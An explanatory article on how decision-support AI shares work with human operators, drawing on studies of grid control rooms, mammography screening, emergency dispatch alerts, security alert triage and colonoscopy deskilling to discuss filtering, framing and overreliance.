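# Dividing work between AI decision support and human operators

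## What operators do and which parts an AI can take over

An operator is a trained person who monitors a live process or case and decides what to do about it, often under time pressure. Operators include pilots, air traffic controllers, emergency dispatchers, engineers in power-grid control rooms, analysts who watch a company's network for break-ins, intensive-care physicians, and battle managers, the military officers who direct forces during a fight. They receive more information than they can read, and waiting until they are certain can make the outcome worse.

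Decision support is software that helps a person decide without carrying out the decision itself. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date it to the 1970s. At that time it consisted largely of elaborate decision trees, to which designers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now train much of this software on data instead. It can pick out vehicles in a video feed, combine radar and intercepted messages into one picture of an area, draft a briefing, or rank possible courses of action.

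Part of the demand on operators comes from the processes they control. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) report in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that grid operators now face more frequent congestion with narrower safety margins and must gather the information they need from several separate systems. In air traffic control, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that an airspace's capacity depends mainly on how much traffic its controllers can monitor, and that air traffic is projected to grow by 2% a year.

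### Four functions, each with its own level

A widely used scheme for describing what a machine does for an operator comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguish four functions:

- Information acquisition is collecting, filtering, ranking and highlighting data.
- Information analysis is combining data into a diagnosis, forecast, risk score or summary.
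- Action selection is proposing, ranking or choosing what to do.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

Decision support can go as far as selecting an action. Software that also carries out the action is automatic control, even if a person is watching.

Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Highlighting a reading, for example, automates acquisition less than filtering does, because highlighting leaves the other readings on the screen. Extending a trend line ten minutes ahead automates analysis less than merging a dozen measurements into one score. One system can also automate different functions to different degrees. A bedside heart monitor collects its readings with no human help, does a little analysis when it compares them with an alarm threshold, and suggests no action.

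Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a tool for deciding what to automate and how far. Their main criterion is how a given arrangement affects human performance, and the machine's reliability and the severity of a bad outcome are secondary. This ordering rests on the premise that automation changes what the human does and can add coordination work, so a designer cannot assume that the rest of the operator's job will stay the same when a machine takes over part of it.

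An earlier report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), set out ten levels of sharing a job between a person and a computer. In the wording that Parasuraman and colleagues later gave the scale, the computer offers no assistance at level 1 and a complete set of alternatives at level 2. At level 4 it suggests one alternative. At level 5 it executes that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has only a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

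The step from level 4 to level 5 marks the limit of decision support as defined above, though in a control room the difference may be a single button. A more serious problem with the scale is that it covers only choosing and acting. A program that selects which of four thousand alarms reach the screen, but proposes nothing, therefore counts as offering no assistance, even though it may have influenced the outcome more than a program that lists every alternative. Sheridan was later surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

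Researchers who want a single measure now use the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. The degree rises as the machine takes on later steps and performs each step more fully. The measure is convenient for pooling experiments, as a meta-analysis has done, but two systems with the same degree can leave an operator with quite different work.

### The decision loop and situation awareness

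Military writers usually describe the same work using the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces the loop to air combat in Korea, where Boyd flew the F-86 fighter and noticed that a pilot who completed these steps faster than the opponent gained a decisive edge. Wood and colleagues use the loop to classify decision-support software. Software that parses raw intelligence and builds a coherent picture from it supports the observe and orient steps, and software that generates and ranks courses of action supports the decide step.

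Psychologists who study operators more often start from situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gave the idea its standard form, with three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Attention and working memory limit how much of this a person can do, which is a large part of the case for giving operators help.

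| Function | Loop step | Situation awareness | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Observe | Level 1, perceiving the facts | Filtering requires a judgement about what matters, which already belongs to orienting |
| Information analysis | Orient | Levels 2 and 3, comprehending and projecting | Orienting also draws on training, culture and past experience; software can complete an analysis that the operator never absorbs |
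| Action selection | Decide | None; awareness feeds the choice | A practised response can run from orienting to acting with no separate choice |
| Action implementation | Act | None; the results become new facts to perceive | The loop begins again at this point, while the four functions have no built-in return |

In the middle columns, information analysis is a task that either a person or a machine can do, whereas situation awareness is a state of the operator's own knowledge. A server can correctly identify why a line is overloaded without the operator knowing the cause.

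Boyd's OODA loop fits the table worst. Chet Richards turned Boyd's pencil draft of the loop into a computer graphic in 1995. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025), he notes that the 319 slides Boyd had made before then contain the bare phrase "OODA loop" on only five pages and never define it. Richards argues that if Boyd had meant a plain sequence of four steps, the sketch would have needed no explanation beyond a definition of terms. He reads the loop as an account of how people build and revise a stock of responses they can use without deliberating, and Boyd himself held that orientation governs the other steps. The table is good enough for sorting software, but it describes a fighter pilot's thinking poorly.

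### An overloaded line

Power grids make a convenient example because the quantities are simple. A transmission company runs the high-voltage network, and its operators watch for congestion, which occurs when a line carries more current than it safely can. Viebahn et al. (2025), who studied users' experience with an AI tool for this job, count congestion among the major risks of running a grid because it can set off cascading failures that end in a blackout. The usual measure is the loading ratio ρ, the flow on a line divided by the line's limit. As *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains, a value near one means that the line is close to its thermal limit, and a persistent overload may disconnect it. The line's current then moves to neighbouring lines.

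Take an invented case. A line with a limit of 1,000 amperes is carrying 1,050, so ρ = 1,050 / 1,000 = 1.05. A parallel line has been out for maintenance since the morning, and a wind farm to the north is producing more than the forecast. The operator has three remedies:

- Switching connections at a substation would push some of the current onto a longer route. That brings the line down to 0.92 but raises another line from 0.70 to 0.90.
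- Paying the wind farm to reduce its output brings the line to 0.95.
- The maintenance crew has finished early and can return the parallel line to service in ten minutes, which brings the overloaded line to about 0.60.

Suppose first that the AI only collects readings. It moves the overloaded line to the top of the alarm list, above routine messages. The operator has to work out why the line is overloaded, think of remedies, and try them in a simulator that calculates how the current would redistribute. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe much of today's grid work similarly, as manual exploration guided by experience. Products that help with the alarms are arriving. In *Control Room of the Future*, for example, Choi (2026) presents an alarm dashboard whose AI model runs on the control room's premises.

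If the AI also names the cause, the display reads "wind output above forecast" and projects a ratio of 1.12 in twenty minutes. The operator then only has to judge whether the diagnosis is sound. It is, but the missing parallel line is just as much a cause. Describing the event as a wind problem is an example of framing, which means presenting a situation as being of a certain kind, so that some facts and options stand out and others are easier to miss. This description suggests moving the current or curbing the wind farm, but not calling the maintenance crew.

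Next the AI proposes the switching action, with a predicted ratio of 0.92 and a confidence of 90%. This help is useful because switching options multiply so quickly that even a small test grid has far more than a person can try by hand in a few minutes. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management* (2025) describes a workflow in which the operator can accept such a recommendation, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for another action. The software can also propose more than one action. GridOptions, a tool in use at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, looks up to 24 hours ahead and gives evidence for and against a range of remedies. Koster and colleagues credit this design with reducing both blind acceptance and blind rejection.

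In the last version, the AI operates the switches and then reports what it has done, which is level 7 on the old scale. Language models already do this in simulation. In *RestoreBench* (2026), a test built on grid models whose power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution, a model in the role of "Analyst" diagnoses the failure and proposes one manoeuvre. Another, the "Executor", runs up to eight diagnostic checks per round, selects the specific manoeuvre and previews it on a copy of the grid. On a real grid, implementation also involves communicating with other people. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), a current procedure of the main Texas grid operator, if staff cannot clear congestion by the prescribed measures and the system has become unreliable, they must issue an emergency notice, have a colleague make a hotline call, and coordinate recovery with the companies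 concerned.

Real operators do not follow these steps in order, and critics object that stage models divide what people do as one activity. Evidence from the control room supports the critics to a fair extent. Koster and colleagues asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that how they decided depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. The researchers used those sessions to design patterns of cooperation for future tools. In the pattern for planning some hours ahead, the operator looks through the AI's proposed plans, notices that most of the effective ones share one substation arrangement, keeps that arrangement fixed and asks for a new calculation. The operator is learning what the problem is by looking at solutions, but in a stage model all of this would be classed as action selection and the analysis would be overlooked.

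The objection counts against the four functions as a description of human psychology. They still work as a description of software, because one can check whether a given product proposes an action. But the objection makes it less plausible that a designer can hand the early functions to an AI without affecting how the human chooses.

### Holding the decision with little left to decide

In the overloaded line example, suppose the AI collects and analyses information and recommends actions, but does not operate the switches. The crew's message that it has finished early is in a maintenance log, which the AI ranks as routine and keeps off the main screen. The operator sees a wind problem, a proposed switching action, a predicted ratio of 0.92 and a clock, and accepts the proposal. The operator formally made the decision and could have refused, but never saw the remedy that would have lowered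 the ratio most.

This is a constrained decision, meaning that the human formally makes it, but earlier AI steps have removed or hidden a fact, an option, or another reading of the situation that the human needed to decide otherwise. This can happen to a careful operator, and the outcome can still be good, as the switching action in the example would have worked. Overreliance means following AI support where it is wrong or leaves out something that matters. Training or extra vigilance may reduce it when the error is visible, but vigilance helps less when nothing on the screen looks wrong. The Analyst in *RestoreBench* is an extreme case by design, since it cannot query the grid and must judge only from the information in its input. A human operator can call someone to check, but needs some reason to do so.

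Filtering what an operator sees does not always constrain the decision. Without the AI, the crew's message would have been one of several hundred, and an operator with a line at 1.05 might well have missed it. Whether the filter constrains the operator depends on what the same person would have noticed and considered unaided in the same few minutes, which has to be tested by experiment. The results may differ between a tired dispatcher at four in the morning and a rested planner working a day ahead.

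A human can therefore formally hold the final decision but have little left to decide. The question is at which step this begins and what to do about it. The concern predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator, who typically remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at any level of automation, on the ground that people cannot keep track of a system by watching it passively.

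One response is to limit AI to information acquisition and analysis, so that a person still has to think of an action and defend it. In the example, this would have removed the switching proposal but not the hidden message or the wind diagnosis. The opposite response is based on the operator's own error rate. If the AI's switching proposals are right more often than the alternatives operators choose, overriding them leaves the line worse off on average.

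## When AI collects, filters and highlights the information

An AI that only collects, filters and highlights information leaves the operator to interpret the situation and choose an action, but it determines much of what the operator looks at. The software scores each incoming sensor reading, phone call, image or log entry, then uses the scores to remove some items, sort the rest, mark a few or raise an alarm.

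The difference between filtering and highlighting matters most when the software has scored an item wrongly. A careful operator can still find an item that the software failed to highlight, but not one that it filtered out. In practice, ranking also acts as a filter when the list is too long to read in full, even though it removes nothing. An analyst with a thousand alerts and time for fifty won't see the rest, so the cut-off depends on how busy the analyst is.

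### The arithmetic of rare events

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Sensitivity is the share of real events it passes on, and specificity is the share of harmless events it removes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 events are real, and a filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. On average it passes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real events and 0.10 × 9,990 = 999 harmless ones. A reviewer who sees only these events can find, on average, at most 95% of the real ones, and has to pick them out of a list in which fewer than 1 item in 100 is real.

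The share of the list that is real has a name, the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of all events that are real, then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The filter passes mostly false alarms mainly because real events are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events were real, the same filter would pass 950 real and 900 false ones, and a reviewer would be right to take every item seriously.

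A designer can shorten the list by raising the threshold, the score above which the software passes an event on, but this removes real events as well as false ones. The table uses the same 10 real events in 10,000 and adds three invented settings to the one above.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real events passed | False events passed | Share of list that is real | Real events lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
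| Low | 99% | 70% | 9.9 | 2,997 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| As above | 95% | 90% | 9.5 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| High | 80% | 99% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 2 |
| Very high | 60% | 99.9% | 6 | 10 | 37.5% | 4 |

Whether a low threshold is the more cautious choice depends on how much time the reviewer has. At one minute per item, the low-threshold list, with 95% sensitivity, takes 17 hours to review. A reviewer who has two hours and checks items in no particular order will get through 120 of them and see about one real event. The high-threshold list takes less than two hours to review and contains eight real events. Sorting the longer list by score would show the same reviewer those eight within the two hours and keep the other items available, which is a good reason to prefer ranking items to removing them.

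Operators don't see the real events a filter misses unless they check what it discards. At 95% sensitivity, the roughly 8,990 items discarded from each batch of 10,000 contain an average of 0.5 real events. A team that checks a random 1% of the discards, about 90 items per batch, will find a missed event about once every 200 batches. Checking the items just below the threshold finds more missed events for the same effort, but it will not find the kinds of events that the software scores as clearly harmless.

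For highlighting, the calculation needs two further numbers: m, the share of marked real events that the operator notices, and u, the share of unmarked real events that the operator notices. The operator then finds

sensitivity × m + (1 − sensitivity) × u

of all real events. A filter is the special case in which u is zero. Say an unaided operator finds 80%. With marks, m rises to 98%, but the operator relies on them and u falls to 40%. The total is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 95%, a large improvement. Yet for the events that the software does not mark, the operator has become half as good as before. If those happen to be the dangerous ones, the average conceals the loss.

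### Marked targets and more important unmarked ones

Psychologists have measured this trade-off with attention cues, which are arrows, frames or small maps that direct a person to a place in a scene. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, sets out a standard model of how long an unaided search takes:

T = a + tN/2.

Here a is the time to confirm and report the target, t is the time to inspect one object and reject it, and N is the number of other objects in view. On average, the searcher finds the target after inspecting half of them. A perfect cue reduces the time to a + t, because only one object needs inspecting. With 40 objects at a quarter of a second each, the inspection time falls from 5 seconds to a quarter of a second. Warden reports that in an earlier experiment with a head-mounted display, perfect cues saved an average of 3.28 seconds per search and reduced errors.

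In this model, the searcher stops after finding a target. This does no harm if there is only one, but if there is a second, unmarked target, a cue to the first can lead the searcher to stop before looking at the part of the scene that contains the second.

Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, studied cueing with 16 military personnel, who looked for targets camouflaged in terrain while also doing a terrain association task. They varied the cues' reliability and showed the terrain at two levels of detail. Half the participants actively navigated through the scene. In this line of experiments, cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, including unmarked targets of higher priority. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling.

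Warden's three newer experiments were a harder test of that finding. Participants searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and a less expected, high-priority target, which never had one. The first experiment used a wide desktop display, the second an augmented-reality headset, and the third a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues improved the search in all three. Participants also tended to follow cues that pointed to the wrong object, slightly more so when two cues agreed. But Warden found only a trend toward tunnelling. These results fit the title of an earlier study of imperfect cues in a headset by Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

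The evidence that people follow wrong highlights is therefore stronger than the evidence that they miss important things that aren't highlighted. This may be partly because an experimenter can surprise a participant only a few times before the participant starts watching for surprises, so each person supplies little data on the events that matter most. The same difficulty arises in workplaces, where such events are rare by definition.

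### Breast screening

The best field evidence that AI can direct human attention well comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious areas in the image. At least one radiologist still read every examination. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations had only one reader.

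*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 105,900 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

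In an earlier analysis of the same trial, radiologists with AI also found more cancers at the screening itself, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without AI, while their reading workload fell by 44%. In the final analysis, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both analyses.

The higher sensitivity should be interpreted with care, because some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of those also raises the figure. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. As Sánchez points out, MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were larger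 than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). This suggests that at least some of the extra detection was worthwhile, though Gommers and colleagues present those counts as descriptive only.

Results from routine practice are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI. The study was observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the reading workload fell by a third.

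MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters for control rooms because the scores changed the radiologists' work through scheduling, and an examination could go to one reader whether or not a radiologist believed the AI.

### Alerts during emergency calls

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, survival depends heavily on whether the emergency dispatcher recognises this during the call and talks the caller through chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service ran a model that processed the speech in each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the model's alerts helped. Whenever the probability passed a threshold,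 the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert on the main screen or showed nothing.

Over 169,049 calls, including 1,110 for confirmed cardiac arrests of the relevant kind, the model detected 85.0% of the arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But the alerts made no clear difference to dispatchers' performance. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model had correctly suspected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, while those for whom it was hidden did so 22 seconds after it was generated.

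Had dispatchers followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over the whole period. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That is an increase of only 2.7% in such dispatches, and many people would think it worthwhile. Individual dispatchers, however, saw alerts that were right only 17.8% of the time. The formula above gives the same value from a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and 1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls. Under the protocol, a dispatcher who heeded an alert had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. A dispatcher who has learned that more than four in five alerts are false has some reason to keep listening to the caller first.

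Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and they regret not having trained them more. Their figures also support a less critical reading of the dispatchers. Without any alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had picked up, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The model and the dispatchers were largely catching the same calls, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the gain would have been smaller than the 10-percentage-point difference the researchers used to plan the trial's size. The observed gain was 2.6 points, plus or minus roughly 4, so a useful effect is still possible. Still, dispatchers missed 22 arrests in the alert group with the warning on the screen.

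Detecting an event before the operator does is therefore of little use if the operator treats the alert as one more thing to check. In MASAI, a false mark meant that a radiologist looked again at an image that was already open, whereas in Copenhagen, acting on a false alert used up an emergency response. The dispatchers were probably cautious more because of that consequence and the share of false alerts than because of a general distrust of AI, though the trial did not test this.

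### Security alerts

Analysts who guard company networks look for far rarer events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a measurement from one large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, the filter from the earlier example would pass about 1,050 false alerts for every real one. For half the alerts it passes to be real, its specificity would have to reach about 99.99% at the same sensitivity.

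Without AI, analysts cope by filtering alerts themselves. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alerts with blanket rules, skim by severity, and trust too much in the severity scores that security tools assign. Each practice leaves a gap that a skilled attacker can use. Since analysts already don't read every alert, an AI filter replaces a crude human one.

The survey distinguishes software that suppresses alerts before they reach the analyst's queue from software that orders the queue. Suppression reduces the workload more but makes mistakes harder to correct. Such software learns from past alerts and how analysts classified them. Once it suppresses a pattern, analysts no longer see examples of it, so they can't supply the labels that would reveal a mistake. Medical filters have the same weakness, but attackers, unlike tumours, can adapt to the filter by trying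 variations until one produces no response.

How much these systems help working analysts remains uncertain. Ndichu and colleagues grade the 87 studies at the centre of their survey by type of evidence, and only a small subset comes from production systems or real operations. The studies they discuss on joining related alerts into one incident rely overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations. A benchmark can show that a filter removes 90% of the false alerts in a fixed set of data, but not what analysts do with the hours they gain or whether they examine the remaining alerts more carefully. Language models that summarise incidents are now being added to these tools, so the software is starting to interpret information as well as collect it.

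### Colonoscopy and the skill of looking

An operator who relies on AI to spot things may also become worse at spotting them alone. Human-factors researchers study this as return-to-manual performance, which is how well the operator does the task when the automation fails. In colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Performance can be measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems that mark suspected growths on the live image raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

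*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced there. The centres had introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

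If the drop is real, randomised trials that compare AI-assisted with unaided examinations by the same doctors could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it has made the unaided examinations worse. During the later months, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, so AI appears to add 2.9 points. But 25.3% is 3.1 points lower than the rate before anyone had used AI.

But the 25.3% also casts some doubt on the idea that AI caused the drop. If the doctors had only lost some of their unaided skill, one would expect AI to bring detection back to at least the old level. The shortfall was not statistically significant, so this is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with something else having changed at the centres. One possible cause is workload. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose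 from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The largest falls also occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Budzyń and colleagues list all of these problems. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

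Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. A change in how the doctors searched is more plausible. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI, and suggest that the endoscopists were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the process as skill reallocation, in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does reliably and turn to other parts of the work, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating.

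Later evidence is mostly reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure than the adenoma rate.

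| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the beginners while they had it. After they lost access, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. The result is less firm for the beginners, because three of the seven beginners performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and because beginners improve over two years anyway, which could hide a loss.

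Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had AI in only half its rooms, so doctors there also worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes two weaknesses in the study, which covers only one centre and whose team included developers of the AI system.

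Current evidence suggests that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill from using this kind of AI, though they may try less hard on days without it. This evidence doesn't cover people who learn the job with AI from the first day, since even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the system off. Researchers found the drop in Poland only because the trial required the AI to be off on certain days, and a hospital that always leaves it on can't measure what its doctors can still find without it.

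## When AI interprets the situation

An AI may present its interpretation to the operator as a diagnosis, a risk score, a threat label or a written summary. Much of the purpose is to leave information out, because an operator with five minutes and two hundred log lines needs something shorter to read. The information left out depends on which form the AI uses.

A diagnosis gives one cause and leaves out others that fit the same facts, as "wind output above forecast" left out the missing parallel line in the earlier example. A risk score leaves out the reasons for the risk. For example, two hypothetical intensive-care patients with falling blood pressure might have the same 40% risk of needing a drug to raise it. One is short of fluid, while the other has a failing heart and fluid collecting in the lungs. Giving more fluid may help the first patient and harm the second.

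A label also drops the uncertainty. If software marks every alert that scores above 50% as "malicious", an alert at 51% looks the same as one at 99%, and the analyst can't tell which deserves a second look. A summary keeps more detail, but if it doesn't mention blood thinners, the reader doesn't know whether the patient takes none or the software left them out. A summary can also present a conclusion as if it were an observation. A reader who sees "The account logged in from two countries within an hour" may think of an employee whose connection runs through a foreign server, but is less likely to consider that explanation if the summary says "An intruder used the account".

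### Recognising a type of situation

How much an interpretation settles the decision depends on how experts get from a situation to an action. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, interviewed 26 fire commanders about difficult incidents and identified 156 decision points. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. At about four out of five decision points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on that. At fewer than one in eight, the interviewers found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side.

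Klein built the recognition-primed decision model on these interviews. In the model, someone who recognises a type of situation also knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what action is usual. For example, a commander who recognises a fire in an attic shared by a row of houses knows to watch the neighbouring roofs, expects the fire to travel sideways, aims to get ahead of it, and thinks of cutting the roof open further along. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out this action and looks for problems. If the commander finds one, they modify the action or move on to the next one that comes to mind. They choose the first action that seems workable, even if a better one exists.

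If experts work this way, identifying the type of situation largely determines which action they choose. An AI that only diagnoses would then influence the decision nearly as much as one that recommends an action. It would also influence what the operator looks at afterwards, because each type of situation has its own cues to watch. A wrong diagnosis could therefore draw attention away from the facts that would show it was wrong.

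Boyd's view that orientation governs the rest of the OODA loop supports the same conclusion. In his final sketch of the loop, arrows run from orientation back to observation and straight to action, bypassing the decide step. Boyd drew this general thesis from military history and other fields and did not test it on operators, so Klein's interviews are the better evidence.

Those interviews are limited too, because the commanders described their decisions afterwards and people may forget an alternative they considered for two seconds. The commanders had also seen the smoke themselves and recognized the situation from many cues at once. A word that an AI shows on a screen may not call up the same expectations and actions.

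Other experts may reason differently. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares Klein's model with an older account of medical diagnosis, in which clinicians form a few hypotheses and gather information to confirm or exclude them. For someone who reasons this way, an AI's diagnosis is one more hypothesis to test. The paper adds that models like Klein's may describe reasoning better when time is short, which is when operators are most likely to turn to an AI.

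### One transfer of data, two readings

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed a manager whose language model, used for network security, kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the company's normal routines. The table applies Klein's four elements to both interpretations of such a transfer, as data theft and as a routine backup.

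| | Read as data theft | Read as a scheduled backup |
|---|---|---|
| Cues to watch | Recent logins to the server; other machines contacting the same address | Error messages from the backup program |
| Expectation | More data will leave, perhaps from other machines | The transfer will end at about the usual time |
| Goal | Stop the loss and preserve evidence | Get a complete copy |
| Usual action | Cut the server off from the network | Close the alert |

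Each action makes sense if its own reading is correct but does damage if the other is. The backup schedule and the destination address would probably show which reading is right, but an analyst who already believes the transfer is a backup has little reason to check the address. An attacker who knows the schedule could exploit this by copying data when the backup is due to run.

Experts do abandon an interpretation when events contradict it. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying what seemed an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond to the water as expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant had strong expectations about kitchen fires and was in the room to notice that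 this one behaved differently. An analyst who reads "scheduled backup" on a screen may have neither strong expectations nor a direct view of what is happening.

### Language models in security operations centres

Some of the best records of how operators use AI interpretation come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In the largest group, 31% of queries, analysts pasted in a computer command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made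 the decisions themselves.

The 4% is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window without access to the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. It was therefore poorly placed to assess what was happening on the network, so analysts had good reason not to ask for a verdict, whatever they thought about keeping control. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also inferred the intent behind it, pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested follow-up steps, so they could receive a threat assessment without asking for one. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they led to better decisions.

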